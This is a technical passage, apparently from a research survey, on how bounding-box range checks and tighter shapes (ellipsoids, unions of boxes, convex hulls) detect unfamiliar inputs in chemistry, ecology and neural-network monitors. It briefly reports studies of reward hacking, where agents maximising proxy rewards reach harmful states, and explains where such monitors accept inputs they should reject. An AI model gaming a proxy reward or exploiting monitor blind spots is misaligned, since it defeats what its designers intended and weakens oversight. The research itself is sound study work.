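They also tested a version with 50 features, in which each type of terrain produced its own Gaussian cloud of readings. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Lava's readings came from a different cloud, so its reward was arbitrary, and agents that maximised the fitted reward often drove into it. Lava's readings could fall outside the training ranges as well as form unusual combinations, so this version doesn't test the empty part of the box alone.

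Later work also traces *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the written reward but badly on what the designer wanted, to a correlation that holds only in familiar states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic. Under typical human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so a designer might reward speed as a stand-in. An agent that maximises average speed can end up with worse commutes than the human drivers had.

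Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same traffic simulator, with a written reward made of speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. They train the agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation $c$ with the written one under a *reference policy*, the behaviour on which the designer based her judgement. Their theorem guarantees that the agent improves on the reference by at least

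$$c\,P - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{D-P^2}.$$

$P$ is the agent's average written reward, in standard deviations above the reference's average. $D$ measures how much the agent and the reference differ in how often they visit each situation. To achieve $P$, an agent needs a $D$ of at least $P^2$, and the guarantee is positive only if $D$ is less than $P^2/(1-c^2)$. When the correlation $c$ is 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for traffic, $D$ can therefore exceed its minimum by only about 10% before the guarantee stops being positive. When $c$ is 0.9, $D$ can be more than five times its minimum.

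The theorem also requires that the agent never take an action in a state where the reference policy never took it. Otherwise, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be. An earlier training method penalises departures from the reference to prevent such actions, but Liu and colleagues found that its agents still took them some of the time. The network that estimated the departure had been trained too little, and after longer training the agents took these actions much less often. In their simulations of a pandemic and of blood-sugar control, they saw no such actions. They don't report whether the unfamiliar situations in traffic were new combinations of familiar values or values beyond the old ranges, so the result shows that agents leave the data but not that they do so inside the box.

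Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, directly tested new combinations of objects, though not of reward features. In their driving simulation, an agent enters a roundabout with four other vehicles, which were all cars or all bicycles in training and a mix of the two in the test. If each vehicle's type is a feature with the value 0 or 1, there are 16 possible arrangements. Training contained only two of them, but a check that each feature is within its training range would accept all 16.

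One of the agents learned to estimate its future reward from recorded drives. In mixed traffic, its estimates stayed close to those for familiar traffic, but the rewards it received were different. Duan and colleagues argue that more exploration wouldn't have helped, because the training environment never produced mixed traffic.

In a second test, based on the game StarCraft, agents trained in teams of a single unit type and then played in mixed teams. Their success fell by 33.3% with three units a side and by 55.2% with five. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since a model that imitated successful drives and received each vehicle's type as a separate input had close to half as many crashes in the mixed roundabout as the other methods. In all these tests the experimenters placed the agents in the new combinations, so the results show how well agents cope there, not whether maximising a reward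 would lead them there.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) calls the performance of recent methods on unseen combinations of objects "relatively understudied".

Agents in other experiments learned to rely on a correlation and failed when it broke. In the video game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that an agent can learn to watch the computer's paddle instead of the ball, and then misses the ball if that paddle starts to move differently. Both heights can stay within their usual ranges when this happens.

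*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mistake by a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. In training, a formatting cue came with factual questions, which usually needed a search. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics question that needed code, the agent searched the web instead. The agent had seen both the cue and mathematics questions in training, but never together. As in Pong, the mistake comes from the agent's learned habits and would occur even if the reward were entirely correct.

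If two features always moved together in training, a designer can try to move them separately. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tests this with a robot arm that has to learn a feature for closeness to a laptop. In an ambiguous scene with a laptop and a cup, every model trained only on people's corrections to the arm's movements learned to associate high values with the objects' starting position, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the training examples included moving the laptop away, one model, which represents the relations between objects, learned a feature close to the correct one.

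## Have range checks passed cases that a model then got wrong?

Range checks have passed cases that a model then got wrong in chemistry, ecology and tests of neural networks, but few studies measured how much worse the model did on them. Most of these cases come from ordinary new data, so they show how a range check performs when inputs are not being pushed towards a corner of the box. The imaginary diabetes patient, by contrast, came from a search for the best prediction.

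### Eighteen new amines

Jaworska, Nikolova-Jeliazkova and Aldenberg (2005), in *QSAR Applicability Domain Estimation by Projection of the Training Set in Descriptor Space*, examined a model that predicts how readily a compound causes mutations. Chemists had built the model from 88 amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. The paper compared several ways of deciding which of 18 new compounds lay within the model's domain.

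Checking each descriptor's range separately admitted 15 of the 18 compounds, and the model's root-mean-square error on those 15 was 1.96. A stricter check estimated how densely the training compounds cluster and accepted only the region that holds 95% of the estimated probability. It admitted eight compounds, on which the model's error was 1.26.

Those eight were probably among the 15 that passed the range check. If so, the squared errors of the other seven add up to 44.9 (57.6 for all 15 minus 12.7 for the eight), which gives a root-mean-square error of about 2.5. The range check would then have passed seven compounds on which the model's error was twice as large as on the other eight.

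Seven compounds are few enough that chance could explain the gap. If all 15 errors were independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur in about 3 of every 100 such tests. Related compounds also tend to have similar errors, which makes chance a likelier explanation than that figure suggests.

The errors may also come from a missing descriptor rather than from unseen combinations. Alkyl groups, which are branches of carbon and hydrogen, can crowd the reactive part of an amine and change how mutagenic it is, and the model had no descriptor for crowding. Two compounds with identical descriptors could then differ in mutagenicity, and no check on the descriptors could tell them apart. The density check would still appear to work if the crowded compounds happened to lie where training compounds were sparse.

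Jaworska and colleagues also tried ranges along the principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. Seventeen compounds fell within these ranges, so at least two of them were outside the ordinary ranges.

### A larger chemical test

Sahigara and colleagues tested the bounding box and nine other checks on many more compounds. They used two models that use five descriptors to predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living organisms. Both models predict a base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

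Both models were trained on 378 compounds. The first test set was 95 compounds drawn at random from the same collection, and the second was 108 compounds from a different one. The errors below are for one of the models and were calculated from the paper's accuracy statistics.

| Test set | Check | Compounds rejected | Error on accepted compounds | Error on rejected compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
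| First (95) | Range check | 0 | 0.60 | – |
| First (95) | Convex hull | 22 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| First (95) | Density | 29 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Second (108) | Range check | 2 | 0.76 | 2.55 |
| Second (108) | Convex hull | 31 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Second (108) | Density | 46 | 0.64 | 1.02 |

The range check did catch the worst cases. It rejected two compounds, and the model's predictions for them were typically off by a factor of about 350. With the other model, the check rejected only one compound from the second set, and the error on that one was about average.

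The range check also passed many compounds on which the model did somewhat worse. In the first test set, the density check rejected 29 compounds that the range check had accepted, and the typical error on them was a factor of 5, compared with 3.5 for the others. In the second set, if the density check's 46 rejections include the two from the range check, the other 44 have an error of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for the compounds that both checks accepted. In both sets the error is 30% to 40% higher, a much smaller difference than for the amines.

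A density check strict enough to find these compounds would also reject roughly 31% of ordinary new compounds, judging by the first test set, which is a random part of the training collection. A range check with 378 records and five features would wrongly reject at most 2.6% on average. Sahigara and colleagues point out that their stricter checks excluded some compounds the model predicted well, including one in the second set that five of the ten checks rejected.

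Some of the stricter checks rejected compounds that were unlike the training data but no harder to predict. In the first test set, the model did slightly better on the 22 compounds outside the convex hull than on those inside it. It also did better on six compounds whose correlation-adjusted distance from the centre was too large.

A compound near the top of one descriptor's range can have few neighbours simply because such high values are rare, so a low density does not always mean an unseen combination. The test shows that the range check passed compounds with larger errors, but not how much of the difference in error came from dependence between descriptors.

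### Two kinds of novelty

Ecologists separate those two causes more carefully. A *species distribution model* uses records of where a species lives, along with variables such as temperature and rainfall, to predict where else it could live. Ecologists often apply these models to another continent or a future climate, where conditions can be new in two ways. In *univariate* or type 1 novelty, at least one variable lies outside its range in the reference data used to fit the model. In *combinatorial* or type 2 novelty, the variables combine in a way not seen in those data.

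*Predicting to new environments* calls the empty part of the box "implied sample space", because anyone who looks only at the separate ranges treats that part as sampled.

The multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), a popular tool, detects only type 1 novelty, despite its name. A negative value means that at least one variable is out of range, and any other value means that none is. *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change*, a 2026 forecast for the Chinese mitten crab, uses MESS to measure the novelty of future conditions. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub*, also from 2026, tests for both types of novelty.

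Two tests for type 2 novelty are common. The tool by Mesgaran and colleagues measures each point's distance from the centre of the reference data, adjusting for correlation as leverage does. It flags a point that is within range but farther out than every reference point. The other test, from *Predicting to new environments*, cuts each variable's range into bins, five by default, and flags any combination of bins that contains no reference data. With a single bin per variable, it becomes a range check. Five bins for each of six variables give 15,625 combinations, so a small data set will leave many empty.

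### A simulated species

Testing whether a model gets unseen combinations wrong requires knowing the right answers. *Predicting to new environments* therefore uses a simulated species whose preferences the researchers chose. The species does best at a medium temperature, and it does better with more woodland.

The researchers drew 1,000 samples that covered the full ranges of temperature and woodland but left out some combinations of the two. To these samples they fitted a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per variable, and boosted regression trees, which add up many small steps. They then used both models to predict across the whole box.

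Both models reproduced the species' preferences well when the samples covered every combination. When some combinations were missing, the additive model extended its curves into the gap. The trees repeated the value from the nearest sampled conditions, which made them inaccurate where woodland was dense, especially at temperatures too low or too high for the species. A range check would have accepted all of those points.

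The standard plots of the fitted model didn't reveal the error because they show how the prediction changes with one variable while the others stay at their averages, where the trees did reasonably well. The researchers therefore proposed plots that also set the other variables to their lowest and highest values and mark which combinations occur in the data.

The additive model had an advantage in this test because the simulated species responded to each variable in a simple way that smooth curves could extend. The researchers warn that additive models won't always extrapolate well and that trees sometimes will. When a combination of values is unseen, the prediction depends on how the model fills gaps, which the range check doesn't test.

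They then fitted the same two kinds of model to real records of black grouse in Switzerland, using six variables. The two maps for 2001 were similar, but the maps for 2100, under a scenario with 7.7 °C of warming, differed substantially, mostly in places with new conditions. At least one model must be wrong where they disagree strongly, but nobody can yet say which. The map of new conditions includes places beyond the old ranges as well as new combinations within them. After so much warming, many places could be outside the old temperature range, and a range check would have flagged those.

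### How much territory has new combinations?

The share of in-range places with new combinations of features varies widely among models applied to new territory. The counts below all come from the test based on adjusted distance and include the earlier result for the shrub *Acacia cyclops*. The two for whales are worked examples from the documentation of dsmextra, an R package that includes this test.

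| Species and area | Places with every variable in range | New combinations among them |
|---|---|---|
| *Acacia cyclops*, worldwide | 10,785 | 6,617 (61%) |
| Sperm whales, off the US east coast | 5,220 | 45 (0.9%) |
| Beaked whales, half of the North Atlantic | 88,187 | 0 or 2 |

For the beaked whales, a range check would already reject another 22,067 places, a fifth of the total, nearly all because of their chlorophyll levels. The test then finds either no new combinations or two, depending on whether the analyst first takes logarithms and square roots of the variables.

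Other studies also found few new combinations of values. *Quo Vadis, Orthotrichum pulchellum?*, which projected a model of a moss across Europe, describes the effect of such combinations as negligible. In *High‐resolution distribution modeling of a threatened short‐range endemic plant*, the new conditions were mostly on high ground, beyond the training ranges, and the relationships between variables stayed stable.

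The counts are low partly because the same physical processes often link the variables in both places. Deep water tends to be far from shore on both sides of an ocean, so a model trained on one side and applied to the other is given familiar combinations of depth and distance. The acacia model, by contrast, was applied to the whole world, including climates that combine temperature and rainfall in ways the reference region does not.

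The test is also lenient. It flags a point only if it is farther out than the most extreme reference point, so one unusual record can make the accepted region much larger. The sperm-whale example shows this effect. The test finds 213 new combinations with three variables (depth, surface temperature and plankton growth), but only 45 when two more are added (distance to the nearest underwater canyon or seamount, and the energy of ocean eddies).

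A combination of values that is absent from the survey is still absent when variables are added. At most 26 of the 213 places could have moved to the other category because a new variable was out of range. So with five variables, the test passed at least 142 places that it had flagged with three. By this measure, an extra variable never brings a point closer to the centre, but it can push the most extreme survey record much farther out, and that record sets the limit.

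The beaked-whale data show the same pattern. After the transformations, depth and distance to a canyon or seamount alone produce 905 new combinations, but adding the other two variables reduces that number to zero. With nearly 125,000 survey records, at least one is likely to be extreme enough to extend the limit considerably. *Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions* notes that this method can give a conservative estimate of novelty.

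When the test flags a place, it can identify the variable most responsible by leaving out one variable at a time and finding which omission brings the place closest to the centre. For the sperm whales, plankton growth was most responsible in 39 of the 45 cases. An ecologist can then check whether the survey missed certain waters or whether the satellite estimate is wrong there.

### Do combination tests reduce errors?

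A later experiment, whose data are public as *Data from: How far can I extrapolate my species distribution model?* (2023), tested whether such flags improve predictions. The researchers simulated 760 species and fitted six kinds of model to each, 4,560 models in all. They compared each model's predictions with the species' true preferences at 584,521 places around the world. Wherever a check found new conditions, they replaced the prediction with zero, meaning the species could not live there.

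This cut the average error from about 0.25 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect habitat. But the range check reduced the error about as much as established checks that also consider combinations of features, so on this evidence checking combinations adds little.

However, there was little for those checks to detect in this experiment. Every model used only two variables, the first two principal components of 19 climate measures. Principal components are uncorrelated across the data used to calculate them, so using them removed most of the dependence between climate variables before the test began. With two uncorrelated Gaussian variables, the data fill 79% of the box. The box would have been far emptier if the comparison had kept all 19 measures.

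Replacing predictions with zero also reduces the error for a reason unrelated to novelty. Zero is correct wherever a species can't live, so a check can reduce the error by rejecting unsuitable places for poor reasons, and even a check that rejected half the world at random would correct some predictions.

The experiment's own method, Shape, measures the distance from a new place to the nearest training record, and the user chooses the distance limit. It matched or beat the other checks at some limits. The best limit was lower for species with narrow preferences than for those with broad ones, and an ecologist would have to choose it without knowing the species' true preferences.

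### The corners of a neural network's box

Range checks on neural networks usually apply to activations, which can number in the dozens or thousands. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022), Cheng, Wu and colleagues examined a network that recognises handwritten digits. They recorded 40 activations near the end of the network for every training image and used the box around the recorded values as a monitor.

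They looked for errors at the corners of the box, which they defined by marking off a narrow strip at each end of every activation's range. A corner is the set of states that lie in one chosen end strip for each activation, so 40 activations give 2⁴⁰ corners, or about 1.1 trillion. A corner is *supported* if at least one training image lands in it and *unsupported* otherwise.

Each image can support only one corner, so 60,000 training images can support at most one corner in 18 million. Cheng and colleagues monitored 84 activations in a second network, which recognises traffic signs, and the box for those activations has about 2 × 10²⁵ corners.

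These numbers don't show that activations depend on one another. If the activations were independent and evenly spread, and each strip covered a tenth of its range, the chance of an image landing in any corner at all would be 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, so every corner would almost certainly still be unsupported. The corners are also a tiny part of the box, so we can infer little from them about the rest of its empty space. They matter because the monitor accepts them even though they combine extreme values of every activation.

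A computer can't list a trillion corners in a reasonable time, so Cheng and colleagues used a binary decision diagram, which stores sets compactly. They cut each activation's range into zones and gave each zone a short code. With three bits, for example, the codes from the bottom of the range to the top are 000, 001, 011 and 111. The codes of neighbouring zones differ by one bit, so the number of differing bits between two states equals the number of zone steps between them.

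Each training image becomes one long string of bits. The diagram stores the set of these strings and the set of all corners, which are the strings made up only of the codes 000 and 111. Subtracting the training strings from the corners leaves the unsupported corners. The program then discards every corner within a chosen number of bits of a training image, again without listing the corners one by one.

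In the experiment, the corners differed from every training image by more than three of 40 bits. That isn't very far, since an image could still match a corner in most activations. The method finds corners with no close neighbour in the data but doesn't rank them by how likely a real image is to reach them. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating that probability in future work.

### Confident answers where there are no data

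Cheng and colleagues chose 1,000 unsupported corners, drew ten points at random from each and fed these 10,000 sets of activations into the last part of the network. The monitor would have accepted all of them, but many produced a high confidence in one particular digit.

These points have no correct digit, because they didn't come from images. The network's confidence is unjustified, but we could call its answer wrong only if an image produced the same activations. A sensible response would be a confidence near 10% for each of the ten digits, and the researchers trained the network to give it.

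They froze every layer up to the monitored one, so the activations for every image stayed the same and the box remained valid. They then retrained only the later layers on the original training data mixed with the corner points. For the corner points, the target was a 10% probability for each digit.

Afterwards, the average confidence at these points was 10%. Accuracy on the training images fell slightly, from 99.34% to 99.24%, while accuracy on the test images was essentially unchanged at 98.8%. The network could therefore recognise digits well without being overconfident at these points, but its original training had not penalised high confidence there.

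The retrained network can also act as a second check, since a confidence near 10% suggests that the activations are close to an unsupported corner. But the reported result covers only the corners used for retraining, which are less than a billionth of the total. It is unknown how the network behaves at the other corners or in the much larger empty space away from the corners.

### Can a real image reach a corner?

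An unsupported corner is dangerous only if some input can reach it. Cheng and colleagues first tried to construct such inputs by hand. For each activation, they looked for the part of an image that maximizes it and the part that minimizes it, hoping to combine these parts into a new image. This failed because the parts overlap. On a 20 km/h speed-limit sign, for instance, much of the area that maximizes one activation also minimizes it.

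They then altered a training image in small steps, as researchers do to create *adversarial examples*, which are images changed slightly to fool a network. They designed each step to move the activations into a chosen corner and to make the network confident in a wrong digit. In one case, the activations for an altered image of a 1 reached the corner, and the network classified it as a 4. The range check would have passed this image.

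This is still weak evidence that the corner caused the mistake. The search targeted a wrong answer as well as the corner, and small alterations can make a network err even when its activations stay close to those seen in training. A fairer comparison would run the same search without requiring the corner and count how often it finds a wrong answer.

The search also had difficulty when the strips at the ends of the ranges were narrow, which makes the corners small. When it found no image in such a corner, Cheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether none existed or the search had missed one. Only a formal proof about the network's earlier layers could settle that. If those layers can never produce certain combinations of activations, the corresponding corners are harmless, no matter how confident the later layers would be there.

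### How often and how badly

The damage from unseen combinations depends on how often they occur and how much worse the model does on them. Of these studies, only the larger chemical test measures both on real cases, and only roughly. Between 30% and 45% of the compounds that passed the range check were in sparse regions, and the model's error on them was 30% to 40% higher. In the ecology counts, the frequency ranges from almost zero to more than half, even for models of the same general kind. The researchers chose the points in the neural-network experiment themselves, so it doesn't measure how often unseen combinations occur.

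Together these studies show that a range check can pass inputs on which a model is wrong or unjustifiably confident, but they don't show that unseen combinations cause most of the errors a range check misses. The simulated species with missing combinations comes closest to isolating that cause, because the researchers kept both ranges complete and knew the right answer everywhere, but it had only two variables.

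## Do tighter shapes remove the empty space?

Several shapes accept far less empty space than the box does, but each has a drawback. Some assume Gaussian data, and others reject many more normal states. With 1,000 training records and ten features, the box wrongly rejects at most about 2% of normal states on average, and few tighter shapes do as well.

### Rotating the box

An engineer can rotate the box so that its sides run along the principal components of the data. For features measured in standard deviations, these components are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix $R$, and the variance along the $j$-th component is the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$.

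If the data are Gaussian, the occupied region is the ellipsoid $z^\top R^{-1}z \le r^2$, which extends $r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ from the centre in each direction along component $j$. The rotated box that touches it has volume

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} 2r\sqrt{\lambda_j} = (2r)^d\sqrt{\det R},$$

because the product of the eigenvalues is the determinant. The ellipsoid's volume is $V(d)\,r^d\sqrt{\det R}$. Dividing by the volume of the rotated box cancels $\sqrt{\det R}$ and leaves $V(d)/2^d$. Rotation therefore removes the whole dependence factor and leaves the shape factor.

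For ten features with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the rotated box is about 10,000 times smaller than the original. This raises the filled fraction from 0.000024% to 0.25%, so the rotated box is still almost entirely empty.

That remaining space is less dangerous than you would expect from the percentage, at least for a linear reward. Let $a_j$ be the reward's weight along component $j$ times $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The highest reward is $r(|a_1|+\dots+|a_d|)$ in the rotated box and $r\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_d^2}$ in the ellipsoid, so the rotated box's maximum is at most $\sqrt d$ times the ellipsoid's, or about 3.2 times for ten features. The original box's maximum reached 10 times the ellipsoid's at a correlation of 0.9, and this ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

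Rotation works best when the data lie along a straight line. For two wheel-speed sensors that agree to within 0.5 m/s, the principal components are the sum and the difference of the readings. The data fill 99% of the rotated box (an area of 29.75 out of 30), compared with 3.3% of the original square.

Rotating the box to align with the principal components doesn't reliably help when features are dependent but uncorrelated. For example, data that fill a square standing on one corner, or that form a ring, have the same variance in every direction, so the principal components could point anywhere.

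The rotated box also needs $d^2$ extra numbers to store its axes, or a million for 1,000 features. When a state fails the check, the violated bound belongs to a mixture of features, so an engineer can't tell from it which sensor to inspect. Parts of the rotated box lie outside the original one, which is how it could accept 17 of the 18 new amines when the ordinary ranges accepted 15. Requiring a state to pass both checks excludes those parts.

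### An ellipsoid

If the data are Gaussian, an ellipsoid removes both factors because it matches the region the data occupy. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates this with two neurons whose values form a slanted ellipse. A point beside the ellipse passes a separate check on each neuron but has a large *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance from the mean after rescaling the ellipse into a circle. The engineer stores $d$ means and $d(d+1)/2$ variances and covariances, and sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the radius. If the data are not Gaussian, the ellipsoid may fit poorly and the false-alarm rate may be wrong. For example, if the data form a ring, the ellipse also accepts the empty centre.

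### Many small boxes

A union of small boxes can follow a curve without any assumption about the data's distribution. Place $m$ boxes end to end along the diagonal of a unit cube, each with sides of length $1/m$. Each has volume $m^{-d}$, so together they have volume

$$m\times m^{-d} = m^{1-d}.$$

Ten boxes in five dimensions have a total volume of 0.0001, compared with 1 for the single box. Doubling the number of boxes divides the total volume by 16.

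Real data have some thickness, so the boxes must be a little wider than this. For example, four wheel-speed sensors might read from 0 to 30 m/s and always agree to within 0.5 m/s. If we cut the range into $m$ equal intervals and sort the records by the interval that contains their lowest reading, each box must be 0.5 m/s wider than its interval, because the other readings can be up to 0.5 m/s higher than the lowest.

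| Boxes | Width of each | Share of the original box accepted | Share of accepted volume filled | False alarms, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m/s | 100% | 0.0018% | at most 0.08% |
| 10 | 3.5 m/s | 0.18% | 1.0% | at most 0.8% |
| 60 | 1 m/s | 0.0068% | 27% | at most 4.8% |
| 300 | 0.6 m/s | 0.0025% | 75% | at most 24% |

The last column assumes that the engineer fits each box to its own records. By the same counting argument as for a single box, the average false-alarm rate is then at most

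$$\frac{2dm}{n+1}.$$

Sixty boxes are a good compromise here, since they remove more than 99.99% of the original volume with at most 4.8% false alarms. A curved sheet would be harder to cover, because it takes many more boxes of the same width than a line does, and each box needs enough records to set its limits.

### The monitor of 2019

Henzinger and colleagues used this idea to detect images that belong to none of the classes a neural network has learned. For each class, they recorded the activations near the end of the network for the training images it classified correctly. They grouped these activations with *k-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. They then fitted one box to each group. The monitor accepts a new image if its activations fall in any box for the class the network predicts.

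The number of groups increases until adding another would barely reduce the spread within them. A data set of German traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so the researchers used coarser groups and enlarged every box by 10%. In one test on handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms.

They also tried *octagons*, which limit the sum and the difference of every pair of features as well as each feature's range. An octagon would describe the wheel sensors' occupied region exactly, with a limit of 0.5 m/s on every difference. But an octagon has $2d^2$ limits, and by the counting argument each one is another chance of a false alarm. For 40 activations, it has 3,200 limits, while a box has 80. On the digits, boxes in four layers of the network detected more unfamiliar images than octagons in one layer,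 with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. An octagon also can't detect a dependence among three features if every pair of them looks independent.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) was the first to measure how much space the grouping removed. It divides the large box into cells and counts those that the small boxes touch. In its worked example, five points in two groups give two boxes that touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. The boxes cover only 12.5% of the large box's area, so the count overestimates the space they fill. However, the count still works when a small box is flat in some direction and has no volume.

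In tests on digits and pictures of clothing, monitors built from smaller groups rejected more of the clothing. In most cases they began to reject more digits only when the groups became very small, so the usual boxes had been looser than necessary. A group with a single record gives a box that accepts only that record.

### Counting violated bounds

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* (Yahiaoui et al., 2026) uses different sets of features to group the training data and to fit the boxes, because distances between points become less informative when there are many features. For image networks, it groups the training images of each class by how much of the image activates each of the network's channels. It then fits the boxes to a longer list of measurements, including each channel's lowest and highest activation.

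The method also gives each new image a score instead of labeling it "inside" or "outside". For each box of the predicted class, it counts the bounds that the image falls outside, and the lowest count is the score. An image inside any of these boxes scores zero.

Counting the bounds an image violates is more lenient than rejecting every image that falls outside all the boxes, which matters when the groups are small. The number of groups in each class is the square root of the number of training images in that class. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, which makes 22 groups of about 23 images. A range set by 23 values misses a new value from the same source 8% of the time. With hundreds of measurements, a normal image will probably violate some bounds of every box, so the strict rule would reject most normal images.

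The researchers tested the score on networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The "far" test images, such as digits and textures, were very different from the training photographs, while the "near" ones were similar photographs of other things. Each result below is how often, as a percentage, a score ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

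| Score | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated bounds | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Violated bounds, averaged over classes | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 80.0 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 58.7 |
| Refined Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 89.8 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
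| Network's confidence in its answer | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 80.3 |

The boxes did best on the far images. On the near images for CIFAR-100, the basic count did worse than the network's confidence. Averaging the counts over all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives each class, closed most of that gap. Averaging helped because the network often confuses similar classes, and the count for the wrong class carries little information about the image. The best competing score on these images, GEN, is computed from the network's outputs and reached 81.3.

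The boxes used measurements from more layers than the Mahalanobis distance did, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of shape. When Yahiaoui and colleagues restricted the boxes to the last layer before the output, the far result for CIFAR-100 fell from 88.0 to 83.5, but the near result rose from 77.5 to 79.6. The extra measurements helped recognise textures and digits, but for photographs similar to the training images they mostly added bounds that normal images also violate.

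### How the grouping changes the volume

The method of grouping can matter more than the number of groups. *Single linkage* joins groups whose nearest members are close, so it produces long chains. A chain can stretch between opposite corners of the data, which makes its box almost as large as the box around everything. Increasing the number of groups often just splits off a few isolated records at the edges. Their boxes are tiny, but the main chain keeps its large box. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' tests, adding groups made almost no difference with single linkage, which they attribute to the boxes' nearly constant volume.

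*Complete linkage* joins groups only if their farthest members are close, which keeps each group compact. Using more of these groups improved detection on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. It made detection slightly worse on the near images for CIFAR-100, because each group had too few images to estimate the lowest and highest value of each measurement. K-means did worse than complete linkage.

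These scores measure how well a monitor separates particular collections of images. A monitor could score well and still accept a large empty volume, because most of that volume may contain no image that anyone would submit.

### The cost of tight boxes

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, measured the drawback of tight boxes on a small language model trained further on medical exam questions. They fitted boxes to groups of the model's internal feature vectors so that a monitor could reject questions on other subjects, then tested the monitor on reworded medical questions, which it should accept.

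The researchers widened each box on every side by a chosen number of standard deviations. They later retrained the model so that a question and its rewording would produce similar features, and widened the boxes just enough to accept 95% of a separate set of medical questions.

| Monitor | Reworded medical questions rejected | Anatomy rejected | Nutrition rejected | Law rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
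| Boxes widened by 0.2 | 64% | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| Boxes widened by 1 | 9% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| Ellipsoid | 6% | 24% | 35% | 81% |
| Boxes after retraining | 3% | 55% | 91% | 95% |
| Ellipsoid after retraining | 7% | 25% | 35% | 96% |

Before retraining, the tight boxes rejected nearly two thirds of the questions they should have accepted. Widening them enough to fix this made them worse than a single ellipsoid at recognising law questions and about equal on anatomy. The boxes became clearly better only after retraining the model pulled the normal questions closer together, so an engineer who can't retrain it would have gained little from them. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and 100 questions per outside subject, so the exact percentages could easily change.

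### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training records lies inside every other dent-free shape that contains them, including the box and the rotated box.

A state is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training records, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Linear programming can find such weights or prove that none exist, as Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*. This is much easier than listing the hull's faces, but the engineer has to keep all the training records and solve a new linear program for every state.

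A hull still contains empty space wherever the data have a dent or a hole. In the example of speed and turn sharpness, the careful drivers' limit on sideways acceleration is a curve that bends inwards. With plenty of records, the hull covers 57% of the box, and the data fill 42% of the hull compared with 24% of the box. The hull excludes a circle of 5-metre radius at 28 m/s, but it includes one of 10-metre radius at 15 m/s, which would require a sideways acceleration of 22.5 m/s², over seven times the limit. If the data form a ring, the hull also includes the empty centre, however many records there are.

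A worse problem with many features is that normal states can fall outside the hull. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured how often test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They used a trained network to describe each image with 512 numbers, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random.

| Images | Training images | Inside the hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
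|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 numbers per image, the hull would reject 86% of normal digits. A range check built from the same 50,000 records would reject at most 0.12% on average, if the test images come from the same source as those records.

### How many records does a hull need?

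Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi from 1988 about points spread evenly through a ball. As they state it, when the number of dimensions $d$ grows, a new point almost surely lies inside the hull of $N$ others if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d},$$

and almost surely outside if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion records. For 30 dimensions it is only 1,092, yet 50,000 digits were not nearly enough.

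The threshold is far too low even for data that fill a ball evenly, which the digits don't. In a 30-dimensional ball of radius 1, half the volume lies more than 0.977 from the centre. Suppose a new point falls there, and a flat cut passes through it at right angles to the line from the centre. The point is outside the hull unless some record lies beyond the cut, where there is less than $10^{-20}$ of the ball's volume. The hull therefore can't contain nearly all new points until there are at least $10^{20}$ records. The formula appears to give the number of points needed before at least one of them lies inside the hull of the others, which is a much easier condition to meet.

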